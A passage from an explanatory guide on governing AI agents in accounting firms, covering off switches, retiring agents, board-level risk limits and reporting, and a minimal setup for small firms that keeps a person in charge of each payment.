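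### Stopping and retiring an agent

An off switch is useful mainly against slow damage. The damage at PocketOS happened too fast for anyone to press one. But if an agent is misposting fees over the course of an evening, it can do much less harm if the first accountant to notice can stop it.

It makes sense to let many people stop an agent but only a few restart it, as many factories do with emergency buttons on a production line. A needless stop usually means a few hours of manual work. Staff need written instructions for that work, including what to do with a half-finished batch of payments. They should also practice the shutdown once a year, because an untested procedure may require a password that only a former employee knew.

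Retiring an agent for good takes more care. The firm should first cancel the agent's credentials and hand any unfinished items to a person. It should then copy the logs, instructions and test results, and keep them for as long as it keeps the accounting records they explain. It should end the vendor subscription only after making these copies, because the logs may disappear with it. The agent should stay in the inventory, marked as retired, so that an auditor who finds its name on an old entry can learn what it was.

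### What the board should do

The board shouldn't own any agent, because nobody inside the firm could then hold the owner to account. The board's job is to set a limit on how much risk the firm will accept and to check that management stays within it. For example, it could rule that no agent may release a payment or change a supplier's bank account without a person's approval.

It also needs information from sources other than the agents' owners. CRI describes the three lines model as a way for boards and senior management to get reliable, balanced information about performance, risks and controls. IIA Netherlands' *Statements of Position* (2026) highlights the head of internal audit's coordinating role in this. That person should be able to meet the board without management present.

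A one-page report each quarter may be enough. The furniture maker's board might learn that the firm runs 14 agents, that three can post to the ledger and one can queue payments, and that two have had no owner since a reorganization. The report could also include the number of errors that staff found after approving an agent's work, and the date of the last test for each of the four more powerful agents. If the same two agents still had no owner the next quarter, a director could ask why. The earlier surveys showed that many boards have not set expectations for AI governance, so this report would be an improvement for them.

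### What a small firm can drop

A firm with 12 employees can't fill nine separate roles for each agent. According to conference slides from GLC Europe on the three lines model, people at small and medium-sized firms often work in more than one line. The updated model is meant to suit organizations of different sizes.

Such a firm doesn't need a central AI office, a risk department, an internal audit team or a formal committee. Koch and Wellbrock's minimum set for small and medium-sized companies has 14 items, including risk and data classifications, rules for passing problems to a person and an incident process. Many of these can fit on the one-page charter. The agent inventory can be a spreadsheet with five rows, and an outside IT contractor can be the technical owner.

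In a firm with a proprietor, a bookkeeper and an outside accountant, the bookkeeper could own an agent that reconciles the bank account and prepares payments. The proprietor would release each payment in the bank's own app and look through the bank statement every month, including the names of new suppliers. The outside accountant could spend an hour each quarter reviewing unusual entries and changes to suppliers' bank details.

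However small the firm, each agent needs a named owner, its own login and an off switch that works when the owner is on vacation. Above all, the agent and the bookkeeper should not be able to send money by themselves. Koch and Wellbrock also consider high-value payments without human approval an unsuitable place to start. A small firm has fewer people who might notice a bad payment, and it may be less able to survive one.
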